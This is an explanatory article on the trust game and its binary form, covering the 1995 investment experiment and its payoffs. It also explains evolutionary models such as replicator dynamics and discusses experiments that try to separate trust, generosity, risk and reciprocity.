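# The binary trust game as a model of how trust and trustworthiness evolve

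## The investment game, the 1995 experiment and the basics of evolutionary models

Economists use the trust game to study trust between strangers. One player, the trustor, holds some money and may send part of it to the other player, the trustee. The amount sent increases before it reaches the trustee, who then decides how much of it, if any, to send back. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) reported the version that most later work builds on. They called it the investment game and had students play it for real dollars.

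Experimenters have repeated the 1995 experiment many times. A smaller group of theorists treats the amount sent and the share returned as strategies that spread through a population by inheritance or imitation, and works out whether trusting and trustworthy behaviour can become established. In *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of the experimental work, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) still described trust as underrepresented in evolutionary game theory, which had paid far more attention to cooperation in general.

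### Rules, payoffs and the prediction

In the 1995 experiment, both players started with $10. The trustor chose a whole-dollar amount to send, from $0 to $10. The experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled sum to return. Returned money was not tripled again. Each pair played once, in separate rooms, and neither player learned who the other was. The procedure was also double-blind, meaning that even the experimenter did not know which subject had made which decision, as Chaudhuri and Gangadharan explain in *Gender Differences in Trust and Reciprocity*. Because trustees were anonymous and played only once, they could not build a reputation by returning money. No contract bound them, and the trustor could not punish them. Berg and colleagues wanted to rule out reputation, contracts and punishment as explanations for any money sent.

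Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, write the two players' strategies out formally. The trustor's strategy is one number between 0 and 10. The trustee's is a complete plan, with a reply ready for every amount that might arrive, and each reply can be anything from nothing to the whole tripled sum. (Some experiments loosen that limit. Croson and Buchan (1999), in *Gender and Culture*, let trustees pay out of their own starting money as well, so their percentages do not line up with the ones below.)

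It helps to put everything on a stake of 1. Let p be the share of the stake that the trustor sends, b the multiplier (3 in 1995) and r the return fraction, meaning the share of the multiplied money that the trustee sends back. The trustor keeps 1 − p and receives a fraction r of bp. The trustee keeps the rest of bp:

- trustor's payoff: 1 − p + bpr
- trustee's payoff: bp(1 − r)

With b = 3, a trustor who sends half the stake to a trustee who returns 40% ends up with 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the trustee gets 0.9. Their combined payoff is 1 + (b − 1)p, which doesn't depend on r, because all the new wealth comes from the trustor's decision to send and the trustee only decides how to divide the proceeds. For a given p, a pair in which the trustee keeps everything therefore has the same total wealth as a pair that splits the proceeds evenly.

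The trustee's payoff above leaves out the $10 that trustees started with in 1995. Most evolutionary models and some experiments also leave it out, which may affect how human players behave. Suppose a trustor sends all $10 and the trustee wants both players to end with the same amount. The trustee has to return $20 if they started with $10, but only $15 if they started with nothing. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, where trustees started with nothing, average returns were 60% of the amount sent in one experiment and 47% in another, compared with about 90% in 1995. The missing endowment may be one reason for the difference, though the 1995 setting differed in other ways too.

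To predict what players will do, game theorists start from the last decision and work back, a method called backward induction. The trustee moves last, and every dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar. Because nothing happens afterwards, a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing (r = 0), whatever the trustor sent. A trustor who foresees this faces a payoff of 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0, and so sends nothing and keeps the original stake. These two strategies form the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one available at every point the game might reach, including points it never does reach.

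The trustor's half of that argument needs more assumptions than the trustee's. Jiang and colleagues call keeping everything a dominant strategy for the trustee, because it pays best whatever the trustor has done. This requires only that the trustee prefer more money to less. For the trustor to send nothing, the trustor must also work this out and believe it of a stranger. According to Smith and Wilson, the prediction also assumes that players look ahead and reason about each other's choices, that the encounter has no past or future for either of them, and that both know all the payoffs. If trustors send money anyway, any of these assumptions, or the assumption of selfishness, could be wrong.

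Sending money earns the trustor more than keeping it all if 1 − p + bpr > 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by p gives br > 1, or r > 1/b. The threshold 1/b is called the break-even return. With tripling it is one third, so a trustor who sends $6, which becomes $18, needs $6 back to break even. Because p cancels out, the threshold is the same however much the trustor sends. The experiment in *Information exchange in laboratory markets* uses the same threshold to define betrayal, counting a trustee as a defector if the trustor gets back less than they sent.

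For a given r, the trustor's payoff is linear in p, with slope br − 1. A trustor who knew r and wanted only money would therefore send everything when r is above 1/b and nothing when it is below. A trustor who sends $4 or $6 must have some further reason, such as a dislike of risk. When r is between 1/b and 1, both players end up better off than if the trustor had sent nothing, which is why that predicted outcome looks so wasteful.

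Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi trace the idea of a trust situation to the sociologist James Coleman, who gave it four features. The trustor acts voluntarily, and time passes between the trustor's decision and the trustee's. The trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the trustor extends it, and full abuse leaves the trustor worse off than not trusting. The investment game has all four features. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi add a fifth that makes such situations economically interesting: trust must increase the pair's total earnings.

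### What the players did

Thirty of the 32 trustors sent money. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online teaching summary of the 1995 paper, five sent the full $10, one sent $8, three sent $7, five sent $6 and six sent $5. The other ten sent between $1 and $4. The amounts add up to $165, an average of $5.16 across all 32 trustors.

Trustors sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so they lost an average of about $0.50. (EconPort gives the average payback as $4.56, which must be a slip, because it also gives the average net loss as $0.50, and Croson and Buchan report $4.66.) Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned nothing or a single dollar, twelve returned more than their partner had sent, and only four fell in between.

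Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. Their return fractions were 0.48 and 0.34, both above the one third needed to break even. The overall loss came entirely from the 19 trustors who sent other positive amounts. Together they sent $85 and, by subtraction, got back only about $55, a return fraction near 0.22. The $5 average comes from only six people and the $10 average from five, so they are weak evidence that trustees recognised round numbers as a signal and rewarded them.

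Berg and colleagues then ran a second treatment, called social history. They gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 pairs had done and had them play the same one-shot, double-blind game. The report showed how people in this group tended to behave, but contained no information about a player's own partner. Trustors might have noticed how many trustees kept everything and sent less, or noticed that sending $5 and $10 had paid off and chosen those amounts. Trustees might have read the report as permission to keep the money or as a standard to live up to.

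| | No history | Social history |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 32 | 28 |
| Trustors who sent something | 30 | 25 |
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Average net gain to the trustor | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
| Average payback on $5 | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average payback on $10 | $10.20 | $13.17 |
| Trustees returning $0 or $1, of those whose partner sent more than $1 | 12 of 28 | 6 of 24 |
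| Return fraction | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Trustors chose $5 or $10 about half the time, but the average amount they sent rose by only $0.20, which was not statistically significant. Trustees changed more. They returned $1.80 more on average, and the share who kept practically everything fell from 43% to 25%.

The last row of the table gives the fraction of money returned, which is the quantity that evolutionary models use. Without history, trustees received three times $5.16, or $15.48, and returned $4.66, a fraction of 0.30. With history, they received $16.08 and returned $6.46, a fraction of 0.40. Both fractions divide total money returned by total money received, so pairs with large transfers count for more. The break-even fraction is 0.33, so on these numbers trusting a stranger lost a little money in the first group and was clearly profitable in the second.

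That crossing is limited evidence. Social history significantly strengthened the correlation between what trustors sent and what they got back, but the rise in paybacks was significant only at the 10% level, in a sample of 60 pairs. Jiang and colleagues later repeated the design and extended it to five successive groups of players, with each group after the first receiving a report on the group before. To test whether behaviour became more uniform, they measured its entropy, which is high when choices are scattered and low when they are concentrated. In the 1995 data, history had reduced the entropy of the amounts sent from 3.14 to 2.88, and that of the percentages returned from 3.09 to 2.71. In their own sessions, the pattern was weaker and mixed.

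The willingness to send money has held up much better. Across both 1995 treatments, 55 of 60 trustors sent something, according to EconPort's *Investment Game*. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, tested whether trustors sent money because they had not thought the decision through. They changed how they presented the information and gave subjects a questionnaire that prompted them to reason strategically. To their surprise, none of their treatments reduced the amounts invested, and earlier findings to the contrary did not replicate.

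Trustors in other experiments also seem to roughly break even or lose a little. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey by the economist Colin Camerer that found a return to trust of about zero across many experiments. They remark that people who saw the game purely as an investment would be making bad investments repeatedly. Researchers dispute whether trustors are instead expressing trust, generosity or a taste for risk. The results are awkward for evolutionary modellers because observed return fractions cluster near the break-even point, so small changes in trustees' behaviour can decide whether trust is profitable.

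### Kreps's game and the word "binary"

The name "trust game" is older than the 1995 experiment. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi credit it to the economist David Kreps, who in 1990 described a different game in which players do not choose amounts. The trustor either trusts or does not. If not, both players get $0. If so, the trustee either honours the trust, and each gets $10, or abuses it, in which case the trustee gets $15 and the trustor loses $5. Backward induction works as before. The trustee would abuse the trust to get $15 instead of $10, so the trustor declines to trust and gets $0 instead of losing $5.

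Kreps's game has fewer options than the investment game. In Kreps's game, betrayal also reduces the pair's total earnings, from $20 if the trustee honours trust to $10 if not, whereas in the investment game it only redistributes money. The name "trust game" gradually moved from Kreps's game to the investment game, and it now usually means the game of Berg and colleagues or a reduced form of it.

The reduced form keeps the multiplication but gives each player only two options. EconPort's *Trust Game* describes a typical version. Both players start with $5. The trustor either keeps the $5, which ends the game, or passes all of it, and the experimenter triples it to $15. The trustee then either keeps everything, for final payoffs of $0 to the trustor and $20 to the trustee, or returns half, for $7.50 and $12.50. When the economists James Cox and Cary Deck ran this game in 2002, 17 of 30 trustors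 passed their money and only 4 of the 17 trustees returned any. Trustors who passed ended with $1.76 on average, compared with $5 for those who kept their money. The return fraction over all 17 pairs was 0.12, far below the 0.30 of 1995. Trustees who might have returned a third had to choose between half and nothing, which could explain some of the gap. But this was one small experiment, and Cox and Deck attributed its difference from other trust game results to the degree of anonymity.

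In a binary trust game, each player has two options. The trustor sends a fixed amount x or nothing, and the trustee returns a fixed share r or nothing. "Binary" refers to the number of options, not the number of players. The 1995 game also had two players, but the trustor had eleven options and the trustee had about 528 billion possible plans. A plan specifies how many whole dollars the trustee would return for each of the ten positive amounts the trustor could send.

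James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, compares games of this family with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation, in which each of two players gains by double-crossing the other, no matter what the other does. The trust game is a one-sided version, in which the trustee always gains by exploiting the trustor, but the trustor would gladly cooperate with a reliable partner. Trustors and trustees are therefore under quite different pressures, and an evolutionary model has to track both.

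### How evolutionary models work

Backward induction assumes that players reason about the game, but evolutionary game theory does not require them to understand it. It starts with a population of individuals who each carry a strategy and play it. They meet, play the game and collect payoffs, and strategies that earn more become more common. Biologists developed the approach in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour. In their interpretation, parents pass strategies to their offspring and payoff stands for reproductive success. In the social sciences, strategies more often spread because people copy others who are doing well. The same mathematics covers both interpretations.

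A modeller must first decide what evolves, and in most models of the trust game it is behaviour. A trustor carries a value of p and a trustee a value of r, or in the binary version each carries a yes or no. Reducing the trustee's 528 billion possible plans to a single r assumes that trustees return the same share whatever they receive. This assumption is convenient and not absurd, but it is unclear from the experiments whether people behave this way. In 1995, trustees who received $15 returned a larger share than those who received $30, and the mobile-platform experiments also found that the rate of return fell as investments grew. Croson and Buchan found the opposite, but they measured returns against the trustee's whole wealth, including starting money. On that measure, even a trustee who always returned the same share of the tripled money would seem more generous after a large transfer.

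Other models let preferences evolve, and behaviour follows from them. James describes an early example by the economist Robert Frank. The population contains honest and dishonest types, and people can work alone or pair up for a joint venture, in which two honest partners do well but a dishonest one can exploit an honest one. Everyone carries a visible but unreliable sign of their type, and learning to read the signs has a cost. When honest people are scarce, those who look most honest find the cost worth paying because it helps them find one another, and their numbers rise. A selfish person can therefore benefit from having a conscience, even where cheating would go undetected. Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt built a related model, in which the cost of detection affects how many people end up trustworthy.

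Next the modeller needs a rule for how strategies spread. The most common is the replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which a strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The equations assume a population so large that chance has no effect. In their basic form, they also assume that the population is well mixed, meaning that every individual is equally likely to meet every other.

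Take trustors alone as an example and hold the trustees still. A share f of trustors send their whole stake, and the rest keep it. If trustees return r on average, senders earn br and keepers earn 1, so the average payoff among trustors is fbr + (1 − f). Subtract this from the senders' payoff, multiply by f, and the result is

df/dt = f(1 − f)(br − 1)

The sign of the last bracket determines whether senders or keepers spread, and it changes at r = 1/b. This is the break-even return, above which sending is worthwhile for a calculating trustor, so evolution begins to favour senders at the same point. With the return fraction of 0.30 from the first 1995 treatment, the bracket is −0.1, and the odds of meeting a sender fall by just under a tenth per unit of time. With 0.40, from the second treatment, the bracket is +0.2, and senders take over. In a full model, r also changes because trustees are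 under selection too, so neither trend necessarily lasts.

The factor f(1 − f) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing. If no trustor sends, f stays at zero however attractive sending becomes, because the replicator dynamics can only change how common existing strategies are. Models therefore often add mutation, a small chance that an individual switches to a random strategy or to one close to its current strategy. In a social setting, mutation represents experiments and mistakes.

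Real populations are finite, and luck matters in them. Modellers handle this by simulating individuals one at a time under an explicit imitation rule. In a widely used one, an individual picks someone else at random, compares payoffs, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(other's payoff − own payoff)))

Here β is the strength of selection. Suppose a sender earning 0.9 compares payoffs with a keeper earning 1. The sender switches with probability 0.73 at β = 10, 0.52 at β = 1, and 0.5 at β = 0, where payoffs have no effect. Theorists often study weak selection, where β is close to zero, partly because the mathematics is much easier. Weak selection is also a plausible model of cases in which one game has only a small effect on how well a person's life goes. Results for weak selection do not necessarily hold under strong selection.

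In the Moran process, an alternative rule, one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The choice of rule affects whether it matters that the models drop the trustee's $10. Adding a constant to every trustee's payoff does not change the differences between trustees, so the replicator dynamics and the imitation rule above give the same results with or without the $10, provided trustees copy only trustees. The Moran process depends on ratios of fitness, so a constant can weaken selection. The $10 also matters if trustees and trustors copy one another, because it makes every trustee look more successful.

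When two strategies earn the same payoff, selection favors neither, and their shares change at random as individuals copy each other. This is called neutral drift. In a population of N individuals, a single newcomer's strategy that earns the same as everyone else's will eventually take over with probability 1/N. Drift occurs in the trust game when no trustor sends anything, because every trustee then earns bp(1 − r) = 0, whatever the value of r. A trustee who would have returned half does as well as one who would have kept everything. Trustworthiness can therefore drift up or down until someone sends money again and trustees' earnings depend on r.

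Modellers analyse the outcome of such a process in different ways. With the replicator dynamics, they look for resting points, which are mixtures of strategies at which the population stops changing, and check whether the population returns to them after a small disturbance. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, natural selection drives out any rare alternative. A finite population with mutation never settles permanently, so modellers run the process for a long time and report averages, such as the mean p and r or the fraction of time the population spends trusting. The two approaches can give different results for the same game, most easily where drift is at work, because a finite population can keep leaving a state that is only neutrally stable in the equations.

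## What the amount sent and the share returned measure

Experimenters usually read the amount sent as a measure of trust and the return fraction as a measure of trustworthiness, and Ashraf et al. define the two words this way. This is natural because a trustor who sends money loses control of it, and a trustee who returns some gives up money they could have kept. But other motives can also affect both choices. A trustor may send money because they like giving, especially when each dollar is worth three to the recipient, or because they enjoy a gamble. Another may expect a profit and still send nothing, because being cheated would hurt more than losing the money. A trustee may return money to repay the trustor, or because they would share a windfall with anybody.

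In *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, Cox (2000) defines a trusting action as one that creates a gain the two players could share, and that leaves the trustor worse off if the trustee keeps too much of it. "Worse off" covers everything the trustor cares about, not only money, so a trustor who would happily have given a stranger $4 risks nothing by sending $4. A trustee shows positive reciprocity by returning more than they would have given if the same money had reached them without any act of trust. Both definitions depend on comparisons with situations outside the trust game, so Cox ran those situations as separate games.

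### Taking away one player's choice

Cox published the full experiment in 2004, and EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* describes its design. Each subject played only one of three games. The first was the ordinary investment game. The second was a gift-only version, in which the trustor made the same decision and the experimenters tripled the money sent, but the trustee could not return any. The third was a no-choice version, in which the trustor decided nothing. The experimenters gave each of these trustors what a trustor in the ordinary game had kept, and gave the paired trustee $10 plus triple what that earlier trustor had sent. The trustee could then pass money to the trustor. These subjects saw a table showing that the more one player had received, the less the other had, but they did not know that other people's decisions had determined the amounts.

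According to Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, trustors sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63, or about 61% as much, in the gift-only version, where trustees could return nothing. In that version, 19 of 30 trustors still gave something. Cox attributed the $2.34 difference to trust. Trustees returned $4.94 on average in the ordinary game and $2.06, or about 42% as much, in the version where the trustor had made no choice. In that version, 13 of 32 trustees gave something. Cox attributed the difference in returns to reciprocity.

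As return fractions, these averages are 0.28 and 0.12, both below the one third that a trustor needs to break even. Out of unconditional generosity alone, trustees would have returned about 35 cents for each dollar sent, and reciprocity raised that to about 83 cents.

Other runs of the same design give different estimates of how much of the amount sent reflects trust. In Cox's 2000 draft, which reported earlier sessions, trustors sent almost as much when no return was possible as when one was, and Cox concluded that the data contained no evidence of trust. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the design online with a $1 stake.

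| Average | Cox, 2000 draft ($10 stake) | Cox, 2004 ($10 stake) | Mayo and colleagues ($1 stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in the ordinary game | $6.00 | $5.97 | $0.62 |
| Sent in the gift-only version | $5.81 | $3.63 | $0.36 |
| Gift-only as a share of ordinary | 97% | 61% | 58% |
| Returned in the ordinary game | $7.17 | $4.94 | $0.63 |
| Returned in the no-choice version | $5.10 | $2.06 | $0.54 |
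| No-choice as a share of ordinary | 71% | 42% | 86% |

(The 71% follows from the averages in the draft's table. Cox's text gives 67%.)

People seem to send more in the ordinary trust game than in the gift-only version, where the other player can't return anything. Mayo and colleagues found this difference significant at the 1% level, and *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) found it again with American participants recruited through Prolific. The size of the difference is less certain, and so is whether subtracting one average from the other isolates trust. The subtraction assumes that generosity and trust add up, so that a person who would give away $3 sends $3 plus whatever trust contributes. But when Ashraf et al. had the same people make both decisions, 24 of their trustors sent less in the trust game than in the gift-only version, so the subtraction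 gives them a negative amount of trust. They may have been willing to make a gift but unwilling to let a stranger take advantage of them.

### Risk, betrayal and expectation

Sending money in the hope of a return might be no different from any other gamble. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, tested this with 291 students in Mannheim, 204 of whom decided how much to invest. They measured each student's attitude to risk with a standard series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, which half the students made before the game and half after it. Each investor played one of four games with a stake of 10 units. Two were trust games with a human trustee, and investors in one of these saw a report of the 1995 results. In the other two games, a computer drew the return from the 1995 distribution. One of these involved only the investor, and in the other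 a passive person received whatever the computer did not return.

Investors' attitudes to risk affected how much they invested when they faced a computer. Among risk-seeking investors, 90% invested at least 4 units in the solitary game and 100% did so when there was a passive recipient, compared with 63% and 57% of risk-averse investors. With a human trustee, 58% of risk-seeking and 44% of risk-averse investors did so without the report, and 82% and 75% did so with it. Houser and colleagues found no significant relationship between risk attitude and investment in the games with a human trustee. Investors facing a person were also more likely to send everything or nothing, whereas those facing a computer tended to risk about half.

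This is decent evidence that people treat trusting someone differently from playing a lottery, but it doesn't show that risk is irrelevant. The differences with human trustees were in the same direction as those with computers, only smaller. Some of the groups were tiny (the 100% comes from six people), and simple correlations between risk attitude and investment were close to zero in every game, so the result depends on sorting people into three types. The choice of risk measure may also matter. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a study by Kim Fairley and colleagues in which trustors faced one of four trustees and said how much they would send for each possible number of trustworthy trustees among the four. Risk attitudes estimated from those answers predicted behaviour in an ordinary trust game, but the standard lottery measure did not.

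In the computer games, investors put in 5.2 units on average when nobody else was involved and 5.0 when a passive person stood to gain, so they did not invest more when someone else could benefit. This seems at odds with Cox's gift-only version, where most people gave. One possible explanation is that generosity leads people to give when they have no other reason to, but adds little when they already have a selfish reason to invest.

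The feeling of being cheated might explain the difference between people and computers if risk alone doesn't. The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this with a binary game. If the trustor didn't trust, both players got $10. If the trustor did, a trustworthy trustee left both with $15, and an untrustworthy one took $22 and left the trustor $8. Trustors stated the lowest probability of meeting a trustworthy trustee at which they would trust. Somebody who cared only about their own average earnings would require a probability q of 2/7, or 29%, because 15q + 8(1 − q) then equals 10. On average, people required 37% when a lottery determined the same payoffs and 54% when a person did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the difference betrayal aversion. In a brain-imaging study by Jason Aimone and colleagues, subjects likewise trusted less often when a human decided (49% of the time)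 than when a computer decided on a human's behalf (63%).

In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) got the opposite result. They collected decisions from 77 Cornell students as trustees and sorted most of the students into two pools, one 80% trustworthy and the other 46%. Trustors then learned their odds and decided whether to keep $5 or hand it over for a chance of getting $10 back. They also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery with the same odds and prizes.

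| Chance of getting $10 | Bet on the lottery | Trusted the person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |

A 46% chance of getting back $10 returns $4.60 on average, less than the $5 handed over. Most people refused a lottery with those odds, but a majority handed over the money at the same odds when the return depended on another person. Worse odds reduced the share of people who bet by 49 percentage points and the share who trusted by only 16, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant with 75 trustors.

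Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both results are right. They argue that people dislike being betrayed and set strict terms when asked for them in advance, but find it harder to say openly that they don't trust a particular partner when they must answer yes or no. In another of their experiments, over 60% of trustors handed over their money when they already had a partner, but only about 35% did so when they would get a partner only if they chose to trust. The difference between the two results may also have a more mundane cause. An untrusted trustee went home with $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game but with nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, which made refusing to trust meaner. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite data from a different gambling experiment, in which leaving the other person with nothing did not make people gamble more, but they had not tested this explanation in their own game.

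If this account is correct, a binary trust game and an investment game also measure slightly different things. A sender in an investment game can choose any amount and avoid insulting the other player by sending $3, but a sender in a binary game must choose between complete trust and open distrust.

The remaining motive is the expectation of getting money back, which the standard reading assumes. Ashraf et al. had 359 students in Moscow, Cape Town and Boston play an ordinary dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give and the other has no say. The students also played a version where the experimenters tripled the gift, and made six choices between gambles and certain sums. Half played the trust game as trustors and half as trustees, and trustors wrote down what they expected to get back. The trust game came first in half the sessions.

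Trustors sent 45 of their 100 currency units on average and gave away 24 in the tripled dictator game. Background characteristics and attitudes to risk explained 15% of the variation in the amount sent. Adding generosity in the tripled dictator game raised this to 31%, while adding the fraction trustors expected back instead raised it to 58%. Adding both raised it to 62%. A trustor who expected one percentage point more of the money back sent about one unit more. Risk attitude had no detectable effect in any of these calculations.

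Expectations are by far the best predictor of who sends a lot, but most trustors didn't expect to profit. Of the 159 who sent something, 36% expected to gain, 26% to break even and 38% to lose. Ashraf et al. conclude that people know trust doesn't pay and enjoy it anyway. Expectations may not have caused the decisions, because subjects made their forecasts after deciding what to send and could have adjusted them to fit, since they earned nothing for accuracy. The forecasts were mostly accurate, however, except that trustors who sent everything expected about 150 units back when trustees returned only about 100.

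### Why trustees return money

A trustee has no selfish reason to return money in a one-shot game, so returning some shows that the trustee cares about something other than their own earnings. The share returned therefore seems a cleaner measure than the amount sent, but it is harder to establish whether trustees are responding to the trustor's trust.

Many researchers have taken it as a sign of reciprocity when trustees return a larger share of larger transfers. A trustee who doesn't care about having been trusted, and only wants both players to end up equal, can produce the same pattern. Suppose the trustee starts with nothing, as in the experiment of Ashraf et al., and the multiplier is 3. After a transfer of p, the trustor has 1 − p and the trustee has 3p. Returning an amount y makes them equal when

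1 − p + y = 3p − y, so y = 2p − ½

Dividing by the 3p that the trustee received gives the return fraction:

r = 2/3 − 1/(6p)

This trustee returns nothing if the trustor sends a quarter of the stake, a third of the money received if the trustor sends half, and half of it if the trustor sends everything. The share rises only because larger transfers create more inequality for the trustee to correct, though it can look like a growing reward for trust.

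Ashraf et al. used this idea to separate the two motives. They calculated how much each trustee would have to return to recreate the division of money they had chosen in the dictator game. When they controlled only for the amount given in the dictator game, the share returned rose by about 15 percentage points from the smallest to the largest possible transfer. When they controlled for the predicted return instead, the rise was about 3 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A preference for a certain division of money could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent reciprocity.

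This result is strong but has two weaknesses. First, trustees who split money equally in the dictator game returned more than the equal-shares formula predicts after small transfers and less after large ones. Second, Ashraf et al. had trustees choose a reply to every possible transfer before learning what the trustor had done. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi note that some researchers suspect this procedure makes people more detached and less generous, though the evidence is divided. Trustees may well feel less grateful for a hypothetical transfer than for one they have received.

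Cox's no-choice version avoids this problem, because trustees in both games respond to money they have actually received. It also holds the inequality fixed, so the trustor's choice is the main difference between the games. The replications did not reproduce the original result. Mayo and colleagues found that trustees returned $0.63 (34% of the money received) in the ordinary game and $0.54 (29%) in the no-choice version, a difference that was not significant. Drucker and colleagues also found no significant difference and concluded that they could not clearly separate reciprocity from a general concern for others.

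The smaller of these failures to replicate is weak evidence on its own. Mayo and colleagues had about 32 pairs in each game, and the standard deviations they report imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$0.19 to +$0.37 for the difference. That range includes Cox's difference of $2.88 on a $10 stake, which is equivalent to $0.29 on a $1 stake. About half of the people who began the online experiment also dropped out. But the two failures to replicate, together with the regressions of Ashraf et al., make it hard to treat reciprocity as the main component of the return fraction.

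The strength of positive reciprocity may depend on the setting. Cox and Deck's *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives* compared 692 subjects across 11 treatments and found that positive reciprocity depended on the social distance between the players but not on how much money was at stake. The replications may have tested reciprocity where it is weakest, because their players were strangers online, who are about as socially distant as experimental partners can be.

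### How stable the measures are

Average behaviour is fairly easy to reproduce. According to Ashraf et al., Camerer's survey found that trustors typically sent about half their stake and trustees returned about a third of the tripled money. Investment was also robust when Ortmann and colleagues varied how they presented the game. Cox compared the ordinary game in the 2000 draft with both of the 1995 treatments and found no significant difference in what players sent or returned.

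The design of an experiment can still considerably change how much trustors send and trustees return. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications of the investment game, which had more than 23,000 participants in total. Trustors sent less when the experimenters paid only some randomly chosen participants, when the partner was simulated, and when the game took place in Africa. Trustees' behaviour depended on the multiplier, on whether they were students and on whether each subject played both roles. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to differences in experimental procedure. A country's low average may therefore reflect the procedure as much as the people who played.

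The multiplier's effect on returns matters especially to modellers, who usually treat b and r as independent. In the 2011 meta-analysis, returns were lower with a multiplier of 3 than with a multiplier of 2, while trustors sent the same amount, a result Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi call puzzling. Individual experiments that varied the multiplier directly have found the opposite, with trustees returning a larger fraction at 4 than at 2 and at 6 than at 3. A fall in r would make sense if many trustees aim to give the trustor's money back, because that takes half of a doubled transfer but only a third of a tripled one. Nobody seems to have settled which pattern is right. Under either pattern, modellers could not assume that a return fraction measured with tripling holds for other multipliers.

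The wording of the instructions also affects how much players send and return. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment among the Maasai in which the anthropologist Lee Cronk introduced half the games as *osotua*, a local word for a lasting bond based on gifts to people in genuine need. Under that name, trustors sent less and trustees returned less, and the share returned fell as the amount sent rose. Someone who didn't know the word would have concluded that these players were less trusting and less trustworthy. A team led by Ananish Chaudhuri added two paragraphs to the instructions explaining the selfish prediction and pointing out that both players could do better. Trustors then sent more, and trustees returned a larger share.

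Even without a label, players may disagree about what kind of game they are playing. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked subjects how they perceived the two games. Their perceptions of the same game differed substantially and depended on which game they had played first. This is consistent with a result in Ashraf et al., whose trustors sent 52 units if the trust game came first but 37 if the dictator games did. Someone who has just decided how much to give away may see the next transfer as another gift.

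Researchers have also compared the game with the standard survey question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. In several studies, including one by the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues, answers to general questions like this were related to how people behaved as trustees but not to how much they sent as trustors. In large representative samples from Germany and the Netherlands, however, survey answers did predict how much people sent. It remains unclear how far the amount a student sends in a laboratory reflects the broader trust that surveys are meant to measure.

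### What p and r mean in a simulation

In an evolutionary model, a trustor with p = 0.5 sends half its stake because it inherited or copied that value. It doesn't form a view of the trustee, and it has no feelings about gifts, risks or betrayal. But most definitions of trust are about such a view. EconPort's account of Cox's experiment describes trust in terms of one person's beliefs about another's behaviour, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning quote a widely used definition of it as a psychological state that rests on positive expectations. In standard game theory, trustors also predict the trustee's reply before they choose, as *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* explains. A model with an evolving p can therefore explain why individuals send resources without explaining why anyone expects a return.

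Modellers have a good reason to leave out motives, because selection depends on what individuals do and what they earn from it. If one trustee returns 40% out of gratitude and another out of habit, they earn the same and leave the same number of offspring or imitators. A biologist can therefore study whether returning 40% can persist without knowing why each trustee does it. A population can even come to behave as if it held accurate expectations. Sending spreads only when the return is above break-even, so trustors eventually do what a well-informed, selfish person would have done, provided that trustees' behaviour changes slowly enough for them to keep up.

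The defence works as long as different motives lead to the same behaviour, but Cox's experiment shows a case where they don't. Fixing r at zero models the gift-only version, in which receivers can't return anything. The growth equation for senders then becomes df/dt = −f(1 − f), and sending disappears. People in that situation still sent $3.63 out of $10. If p settles near 0.5 in a model and human trustors also send about half, the agreement may be a coincidence, because more than half of the human transfer in the 2004 experiment didn't depend on getting anything back. Selection cannot maintain that part in a model where only the individual's own payoff counts. A fairer comparison would use only the part of human sending that disappears when returns are impossible, which experimenters have not measured consistently.

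Motives also determine how quickly behaviour changes. Suppose trustees who used to return half of the tripled money begin to return only a fifth. A trustor who sends half the stake used to earn 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and now earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, less than the 1 from keeping everything. A person who sent money because they expected a good return would stop once they learned of the change. A simulated trustor with a fixed p continues to send half until it dies or copies another player, so in the short run it behaves more like an unconditional giver than like someone who trusts. To have something closer to a belief, simulated trustors need a rule that links the amount they send to information about trustees.

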